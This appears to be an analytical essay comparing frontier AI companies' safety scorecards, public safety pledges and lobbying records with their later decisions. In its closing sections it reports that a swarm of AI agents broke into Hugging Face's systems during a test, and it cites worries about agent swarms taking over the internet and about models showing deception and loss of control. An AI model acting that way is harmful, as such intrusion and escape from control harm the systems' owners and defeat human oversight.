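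The reviewers also compared what leaders said with what their companies did. They concluded that the reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. The Future of Life Institute therefore calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It made a similar complaint about the industry when it released the previous edition, announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

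This finding bears directly on whether leaders' words reveal a company's priorities, but much of the conduct behind it is political. The reviewers contrasted the public statements of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Google's behaviour towards policymakers. Hassabis may have little control over that behaviour, in which case the gap is better evidence of his limited power than of insincerity. The reviewers also contrasted Musk's personal support for a California safety bill with xAI's silence on most policy questions. A company could also oppose a law it thought badly drafted and still test its models carefully. The divergence is a good reason not to treat a leader's speech as the company's position, but it is weaker evidence of how the company acts when a safety test goes badly.

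The institute acknowledges that its method "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It can't verify what individual companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are true. A company's grade on the index therefore depends partly on what the company chose to disclose.

The five companies that answered its survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, or answering may have given the reviewers more good things to reward. Both are probably true to some extent, but we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

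The institute is also an interested party, since it wants governments to regulate AI companies more strictly. When one edition was released, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants", The American Bazaar reported. Some of the index's indicators reflect the institute's views. The index scores companies on whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and on whether they answered the institute's own survey, though a careful company could decline to do either.

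Those are only two of 37 indicators, so their effect is probably small. The institute made a more important choice when it devoted a sixth of the overall grade to existential safety, meaning a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It notes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover this subject. Six of the nine companies got an F for it and none did better than a D+, which lowers every overall grade. Without this category, though, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would still be the top four, in the same order.

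### Where the rankings clash

Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study but trailed in three other assessments. Google scored 77% and Meta 67% on the White House commitments, while Google DeepMind scored 2.01 and Meta 1.32 on the Future of Life Institute's index. Stelling and colleagues note that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

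They attribute their result to the wording of the two frameworks. Meta described concrete scenarios in which someone might use its models to cause a catastrophe, and made more detailed promises about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". It scored seven points higher than Meta on safeguards but lost that advantage in the other three areas.

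A one-point difference is too small to support any conclusion about the companies. Google DeepMind would have been ahead with four more points for governance, and reasonable scorers could easily disagree by that much when many of the marks they can give are 25 points apart.

The Future of Life Institute's index provides a rough check on SaferAI's ratings. To grade safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but its own reviewers decided the grades. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, reversing SaferAI's order. Both companies had updated their frameworks by then, which may explain part of the change.

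The two companies differ more in areas that a safety framework doesn't cover. For harm that has already occurred, the reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D-. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. A framework about catastrophic risk would not include such a case, so Meta can have a slightly better framework than Google DeepMind despite its worse record.

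xAI's 50% for tone from the top covered only one of SaferAI's 65 criteria. Its overall score of 16% was below the median, which fits better with its failing grade from the Future of Life Institute. Someone who read xAI's whole framework, and not only its general statements about safety, would have found little reason to rank the company highly.

In the index, xAI also fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The ranks exaggerate part of this change because the two companies' earlier scores were close. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI 1.17 and Meta 1.10. Meta's score then rose by 0.22, while xAI's fell by 0.52.

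xAI's loss is large enough to need an explanation, but the way the index works had also changed. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, a new reviewer joined the panel, and xAI stopped answering the survey. Any of these could have lowered its grade without any change in how its staff work. On the other hand, the reviewers cited serious reported harm, including Grok's use to create sexualised images of real people, some of them minors. That is evidence about conduct, and xAI could not have removed it by writing a better document.

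### How much agreement between scorecards is worth

Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in all three scorecards. This is weaker evidence that they are more careful than the others than it would be if three independent observers had examined the companies' work. The Future of Life Institute borrowed from SaferAI, and companies score higher on all three for publishing detailed accounts of what they do. A company with a large policy staff and a habit of openness would tend to do well on all of them, even if its engineers were no more careful than a rival's.

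Openness has some value as evidence, because a company that publishes details gives outsiders more chances to show that it has fallen short. The quotations collected in the scorecards may therefore be more useful than the total scores. In 2025, Anthropic promised that about once a year a third party would review whether it was following its procedures. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, and Naver set an interval of three months. Outsiders can ask each company for the results when its interval ends.

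## Safety pledges compared with later decisions

If a company promises to publish a document by a certain date, or to stop training a model under certain conditions, outsiders can later look up what it did. A general statement about safety gives them nothing comparable to check. It can still be hard to agree on what counts as a breach, because companies reword their promises and critics sometimes remember them as stronger than they were. The comparison is fairer if every pledge goes through the same steps:

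1. Find the original wording, its date and any exceptions.
2. Work out what would count as keeping it, and by when.
3. Find the later decision and the company's reason for it.
4. Put the outcome in one of six classes.

The classes are:

- **Kept:** the company did what it promised on time.
- **Kept late:** it did so after the promise fell due.
- **Changed openly:** the company itself identified what it was giving up, in an announcement or a change log.
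- **Changed quietly:** readers had to compare versions to find out.
- **Broken:** the deadline or condition arrived and the company did not act.
- **Undeterminable:** the wording is too vague, or the evidence too private, to tell.

Under these definitions, a company can avoid a breach by revising a promise just before the promise would have applied, so the date of a change matters as well as its class.

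### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, dated 5 July 2023, announced a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run models. The page also invited researchers to apply for jobs on the team.

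OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that the team had struggled for compute. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20%, and that executives had routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and one disagreed with the others about when the trouble began. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

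A source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team how to count the 20%. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year. The promise could mean 20 units in each of the four years. It could also mean 20 units in total, either as 5 a year or as 1 or 2 a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. By May 2024, OpenAI had clearly failed only on the first reading. On the last, if its capacity had grown tenfold by the fourth year, it could provide the remaining units with under 2% of that year's compute.

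OpenAI had promised the compute for superalignment research, not specifically to the Superalignment team, and it wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. After the team closed, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing" of models under development. If they are right that researchers learn most from current models, other safety teams may use the compute to serve the original purpose better than the Superalignment team would have. But no public data shows how much compute those teams received.

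In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its safety monitoring added about 20% compute overhead, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This figure does not prove that OpenAI kept its earlier pledge. Monitoring today's models is useful, but it is not research on controlling superintelligence, and the pledged and reported percentages are shares of different totals.

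OpenAI has probably broken its compute promise, although the deadline is July 2027 and the outcome can't be known for certain before then. A company that intended to provide the compute had little reason to refuse the team's requests for chips in the first year. The promise was also easy for a careless company to make, since it brought recruits and good publicity at once, while the compute was to be provided over four years.

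### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. In it, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment perhaps the most notable part of a policy that the company was adopting "unilaterally".

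Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such general promise. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone. It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead.
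- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until its own are at least as good.

"Highly capable" currently means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies and will have to use its judgement. Outsiders will usually know less than Anthropic about how close its rivals are, so they will find it hard to tell whether a delay was called for.

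In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. On biological weapons, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped in 2023. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build, such as security that would stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards so loosely that compliance was easy, but this would have undermined the policy's intent.

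The general promise counts as changed openly, because Anthropic announced and explained the change and published both versions. In October 2024 it acknowledged that it had sometimes not fully followed the letter of the old policy, for example by completing a set of evaluations three days late. But in May 2025 it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to some models as a precaution, without being sure that the models needed them.

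Anthropic has a weaker record on a smaller promise. When it announced the first policy, it said it would write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. According to the 31 March 2025 entry in version 3.0's change log, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before developing models at the level below. It reached ASL-3 less than two months later. Anthropic's reason was that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, which is plausible. But the entry covers only the tests, and the safeguards for ASL-4 and above were still largely undefined in February 2026. On 14 May 2025, in the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk.

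Each of these changes may have been sensible. But when a company relaxes a requirement shortly before having to meet it, outsiders have reason to wonder whether the deadline influenced the decision, and they have no way to find out.

Some defenders of the new policy deny that Anthropic ever bound itself to pause alone. A personal post by an insider, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The author concedes that people could easily have thought the commitment was stronger.

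The exceptions in Anthropic's policy became broader over time. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed it to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. A reader commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussed an earlier essay that described such policies as commitments to delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd if that had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Most people who read the 2023 policy would probably have agreed, especially since Anthropic used the word "unilaterally".

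### Whether pausing alone would help

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. It argues that if one careful company stopped while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

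Whether a pause by Anthropic would reduce the total risk of catastrophe depends on how it would affect rivals. As an invented example, suppose each of four rivals has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and Anthropic has a 1% chance, all independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 8.7%. If Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, that chance falls only to about 7.8%. If the pause also raised each rival's chance above about 2.25%, the total risk would increase.

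In this example, Anthropic has to make each of its rivals about a ninth safer by staying in the race. There is some evidence that it influences them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and some companies later built filters against biological weapons that resembled its own. It's much harder to show that this influence would disappear during a pause, or that it outweighs the extra competition Anthropic creates by building powerful models, and Anthropic is judging its own usefulness.

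The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, wants Anthropic to restore the old commitment. Its reviewers describe the retreat by Anthropic and other leading companies as a "moving goalpost" that has undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. Any of Anthropic's rivals can also use its argument. If each reasons that its own pause would change little, none of them will pause, even if all would prefer that everyone did. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and proposes outside oversight of every frontier developer, ideally through national regulation.

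Anthropic also faced competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, with a responsible developer paused and reckless ones racing ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic may still be right that pausing alone would be a mistake. But the old promise was informative because it committed Anthropic to stop even when it had a persuasive reason to continue, and the new policy lets it continue in that case.

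Under Version 3.0, if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk assessment, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Other developers had adopted similar conditions before version 3.0. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI disclosed the change in its announcement of the revised framework.

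Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, presented the company as going ahead and hoping others would follow. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that security against theft benefits society much less if thieves can take an equally dangerous model from somebody else. That is a reasonable point about security, and the condition was public, but readers had to compare the two versions to notice that the company had weakened its position.

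Meta's February 2025 framework said it would stop developing a model that reached the "critical" risk level. A model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic scenarios, so Meta had to compare it with what was already available. Meta could argue that this focuses attention on the harm a release would add, since withholding a model may protect nobody if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta has kept this promise, because they would need to know what its unreleased models can do and how Meta compared them with the alternatives.

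Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure risk against competitors could weaken their standards together. Suppose several companies have equally dangerous models, and each has promised not to release a model that adds to the danger. The first to release breaks its promise, but the others can then release theirs and truthfully say that the danger was already there. One careless company can therefore free all the others from their promises, unless their clauses set a minimum standard. OpenAI's clause partly addresses this, because the company promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

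### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks. The deadline was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). A few more, including NVIDIA, joined later.

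This pledge is the easiest to check because it had a deadline and required a public document. Most of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had appeared by the Paris summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the Seoul pledge. xAI produced only a draft for the summit. It said a revised version would follow within three months, but it did not publish the final version until August 2025.

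Mistral and Z.ai also signed the pledge and broke it. In July 2026, about 17 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full framework. Z.ai appears to rely on guidance from the Chinese government, a strategy for dangerous AI that the institute's reviewers called "complete passivity". The reviewers also accused Mistral's leaders of consistently playing down the risks of the most advanced models. A company that thinks the risks are exaggerated has an understandable reason not to write a framework, but little reason to sign a pledge to publish one. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice, so it may have given regulators a framework that the public hasn't seen.

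DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework either. Neither company signed in Seoul, so neither broke a promise, but all four companies left outsiders equally uninformed.

The promise was easy to keep, since even the lowest-scoring framework in SaferAI's study met the requirement to publish something. The companies had agreed in Seoul to explain when a risk would become intolerable and what they would do about it, but Stelling and colleagues found the frameworks so vague that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept the commitments in them. A company can therefore keep the Seoul promise by publishing commitments that are hard to check.

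### Model cards that came after the model

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without the model card, or system card, that it had promised, and published one on 20 August, six weeks later. In the meantime, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company. They worked for competitors, but their complaint was accurate. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

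If the adviser was right, xAI had done the safety work and was late only in publishing the model card, which matters much less than releasing an untested model. But the card lets others judge whether the tests were any good, and people used Grok 4 for six weeks while outsiders had only his word to rely on.

Whether Google kept its pledge depends on what counts as a release. In July 2023 it promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new models it released to the public. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said that this was an experimental release, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. There is a good case for this, because companies use experimental releases to find problems, and a card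 written on the first day may describe a model that has changed by the time most customers use it.

Google made the model generally available in June 2025 and published a longer technical report with it, so on Google's reading the April model card was early. Critics replied that the public could already use the model in March, and that calling a model experimental doesn't change the harm it can do. The critics' reading fits the 2023 promise better, because that promise covered public releases and had no exception for experimental ones. Under Google's reading, a company could delay its report by calling a release experimental.

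Both companies kept their promises late. These delays are more direct evidence of priorities than most of what companies write, because each had to choose between launching on schedule and waiting until it had told the public about its tests. But this is only a small conflict between speed and safety, and a company that reports on its tests late may still stop a launch when a test finds real danger.

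### Bans on military use

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military applications and gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. The four companies had made different commitments and changed them in different ways.

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words in a rewrite that it said made the policy clearer. After journalists noticed the change, OpenAI explained that it still prohibited using its tools to harm people or develop weapons, but that some national security work, such as cyber defence, fitted its mission.

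Google's 2018 principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but Google said at the time that it would continue to cooperate with armed forces in other areas. It dropped the list of prohibited uses in February 2025. In a post about the new principles, Demis Hassabis and a colleague argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, but readers had to compare the old and new principles to see that the clause on weapons was gone.

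Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024, Meta announced an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, and argued that this would help the United States and its allies stay ahead. In June 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for work such as analysing foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on designing weapons and on domestic surveillance, and later refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use.

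All four companies had a serious argument that much military work is defensive or administrative, and that if careful companies refuse it, governments will buy from less careful ones. Critics reply that once the armed forces have a model, the company no longer knows how it is used. According to the Future of Life Institute, journalists pressed Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children during the American campaign against Iran. He conceded that he did not know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

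None of the four bans remained unchanged, but these reversals are limited evidence about safety culture. Whether to work with an army is largely a moral and political question, and a company could do so and still test its models thoroughly. The reversals are better evidence about how long a company's written prohibitions last once large customers want what they forbid.

### Revising a promise in public

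When a company openly weakens a safety pledge, some people see honesty and others see a broken promise. Both can be partly right. Careless companies are presumably more likely than careful ones to weaken a pledge but less likely to admit it, so the change itself is evidence of carelessness and the admission is evidence of care.

Suppose that 40% of careful companies and 70% of careless ones eventually weaken a given pledge. Of those that do, 80% of the careful companies and 40% of the careless ones announce it. If a reader starts with a 40% chance that a company is careful, these invented figures give the following results:

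| What the company does | Careful companies | Careless companies | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the company is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the pledge | 60% | 30% | 2 | 57% |
| Weakens it openly | 32% | 28% | 1.14 | 43% |
| Weakens it quietly | 8% | 42% | 0.19 | 11% |

On these figures the two effects nearly cancel out, so an open revision is weak evidence either way, while a quiet one is strong evidence against the company. The result would change if careless companies learned that openness earns them credit, because they could then keep weakening their pledges and publish a thoughtful essay each time.

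An explanation of a policy change is weak evidence of openness if the law requires it. California now requires a large developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change to its safety framework. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it may not have been obliged to explain the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. If so, the explanation is better evidence of openness. But this separation may mean that the state can't fine Anthropic for breaching its best-known safety policy.

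Anthropic replaced its old promise with a policy that requires more disclosure but has fewer requirements to pause. The company must now publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders can check whether it does this much more easily than they could have checked whether its safeguards were good enough to avoid a pause. Anthropic must also submit a report to outside reviewers, but only when the report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed significant information from the public version. The reviewers may publish their criticisms. Anthropic also promises a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

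### Promises that nobody counts

Broken promises are more likely to make news than kept ones. Suppose companies made 100 safety promises and kept 90. If journalists reported on eight of the ten broken promises but only one in 20 of the kept ones, readers would hear about roughly 12 promises, about 64% of them broken. They might wrongly conclude that companies break most of their safety promises.

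As part of its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that its nonprofit foundation would, within a year, add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, describes this as the bare minimum and says the timing made it look like a public relations move. It may have been one, but OpenAI did what it had promised. Unlike most of the pledges discussed here, this one specified exactly what the company had to do and by when, and a state official could enforce it.

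The number of promises a company makes also affects its record. A company that makes 20 and breaks three has a worse record than one that makes two and keeps both, even though it kept 17 promises and the other kept only two. DeepSeek looks better than Mistral on the Seoul pledge only because DeepSeek never signed it. A fair record would list every promise each company had made, including the dull ones, before anyone checked which were kept. The pledges in the table below are prominent and mostly controversial, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI companies keep their word.

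The 15 entries show how promises tend to fail. Companies plainly broke only one promise but changed eight, three of them quietly. Looking only for broken promises would therefore miss most of the cases where companies backed away from what they had pledged.

| Pledge | Later decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of its secured compute for superalignment over four years | Closed the team in 2024, after giving it far less than 20% according to Kahn's sources | Undeterminable until July 2027, probably broken |
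| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Replaced in February 2026 with promises that depend on competitors | Changed openly |
| Anthropic, 2023: define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Dropped the part about tests in March 2025, less than two months before activating ASL-3 | Changed openly, at least for the tests |
| OpenAI: safeguards for high-risk models | Added a competitor clause in April 2025 | Changed openly |
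| Google DeepMind, 2024: follow its safety framework | Made adoption potentially dependent on others in February 2025 | Changed quietly |
| Meta, 2025: stop developing models at the "critical" level | Counts only dangers that a model "uniquely" enables | Undeterminable |
| Seoul, 2024: publish a framework by February 2025 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft) | Published | Kept |
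| The same pledge (xAI) | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | Kept late |
| The same pledge (Mistral and Z.ai) | No full framework published by July 2026 | Broken |
| xAI: model card for Grok 4 | Published six weeks after release | Kept late |
| Google, 2023: reports on significant public releases | Gemini 2.5 Pro's card came three weeks after the experimental release | Kept late, or on time by Google's reading |
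| OpenAI: no military use | Removed the words in January 2024 | Changed quietly |
| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | Removed the clause in February 2025 | Changed quietly |
| Meta: no military use of Llama | Announced an exception in November 2024 | Changed openly |
| Anthropic: limits on military and intelligence use | Announced exceptions in June 2024 | Changed openly |

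## Leaders' essays and testimony compared with lobbying and follow-through

AI leaders also tell governments what laws to pass and rivals how to behave. A chief executive who calls for strict but general rules looks responsible immediately, while the company faces compliance costs only if the rules become law. Once a legislator introduces a bill with audits, deadlines and penalties, the company's lawyers can estimate what it would cost. The company's position on that bill is therefore usually better evidence of what it will accept than a speech calling for regulation.

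### Altman's request for a licence

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most powerful AI models and withdraw the licence from any company that broke safety standards. He also asked for independent audits.

A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In a September 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a category that carries strict duties. Someone could sincerely hold both this view and the one in Altman's testimony, despite the apparent contradiction, because OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before the testimony, about a much weaker model than those Altman wanted to license.

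OpenAI's later record is harder to reconcile with the testimony:

- In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and undergo audits. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.
- In March 2025 it asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation.
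- In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".
- In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.
- In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The protection would apply if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

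By 2025, Altman's public statements agreed with OpenAI's lobbying, and both had moved away from the 2023 testimony. Anyone who relied on the testimony as a guide to OpenAI's policy would have been wrong within 15 months, though hypocrisy is not quite the right word for this shift.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a founding donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law. OpenAI says the donations were Brockman's own. They are evidence of what one of its most powerful executives wants, but not necessarily of what the company wants.

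On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Two months earlier, a swarm of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A company that expects regulation anyway has good reason to ask for it and try to shape it, so the timing makes the request weaker evidence that OpenAI had changed its views.

### How the other companies responded to regulation

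SB 1047 and the EU's code of practice gave most of the leading developers a chance to accept or resist specific duties.

| Company | Leader's usual tone about extreme risks | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alarmed | Asked for changes, then thought it probably worth passing | Signed |
| OpenAI | Alarmed but optimistic | Opposed | Signed |
| Google | Alarmed but optimistic | Opposed | Signed, with criticisms |
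| xAI | Alarmed | No company position, though Musk was in favour | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |
| Meta | Mostly optimistic | Opposed | Refused |
| Mistral | Sceptical | No known position | Signed |

A leader's tone would have been a poor guide to Google's lobbying. Demis Hassabis signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, yet Google opposed SB 1047. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Google also asked for a national law that would override state rules on frontier AI.

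In March 2023, the same month he incorporated xAI, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In August 2024 he wrote that supporting SB 1047 was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it. He was one of very few AI executives to support the bill, and his own company would have had to comply with it. xAI has said little about safety legislation, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also noticed. It has been more active when a law threatened its secrets, suing California in December 2025 over a requirement to publish summaries of its training data.

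Mark Zuckerberg has mostly argued that openly available models spread the benefits of AI and make it safer, and Meta's lobbying fits that view. Meta opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the EU code and set up its own political groups to support candidates friendly to the industry. Zuckerberg isn't being hypocritical here, but his consistency isn't evidence that he cares about safety, since a leader who plays down a danger and lobbies against rules on it is also consistent.

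Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has compared talk of human-level AI to an attempt to create God. He argued that the EU should regulate how people use AI, not the underlying models, and in 2025 he joined other European executives in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act. Mistral still signed the same code that Anthropic did. Companies had to obey the AI Act whether or not they signed the code, so a signature is weak evidence of their priorities.

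### Anthropic's record before the pacing essay

Dario Amodei has asked for stronger laws over time. In July 2023, he recommended a testing and auditing regime to the Senate Judiciary Committee (*Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, The American Conservative). In January 2026, he still thought transparency laws were the right place to start (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June, he considered transparency laws and export controls insufficient (*Policy on the AI Exponential*).

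Anthropic's lobbying has matched these requests more closely than OpenAI's lobbying has matched the requests Altman made in 2023, but it has also weakened a bill. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to remove parts of SB 1047, including the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred, and they made many of the changes. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although he was not certain. Someone who had read only Amodei's warnings might have expected firmer support and less concern about early penalties.

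Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Supporting the law was easy for the company, because it already did most of what the law required. Anthropic had more to lose by opposing the Illinois liability bill, which would have protected it too. In February 2026 it also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

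### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

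He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about deception or loss of control from them. Current models show these problems clearly enough to study. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could therefore greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent it on safety.

The plan had three steps:

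1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuing access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company follows its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid some of these agreements, so The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver.
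3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states. The essay described four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

Anthropic could take the first step immediately, while the other two depended on rivals and governments. The first step was meant to make the others possible, because companies will be reluctant to slow down if they can't check that competitors are doing the same. The New Indian Express pointed out that such checks are hard to do from outside. Satellites could count the missiles that Cold War treaties limited, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators could tell the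 difference, but only at companies that let them inside.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and he promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance.

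On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord, promising to monitor what their systems can do and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes these measures as voluntary and notes that the accord signalled that the government would not regulate for now. The companies therefore gained some public credit for Amodei's first step without accepting his second.

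Amodei published more detailed proposals for legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using one internally, and to meet safety thresholds before going further. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

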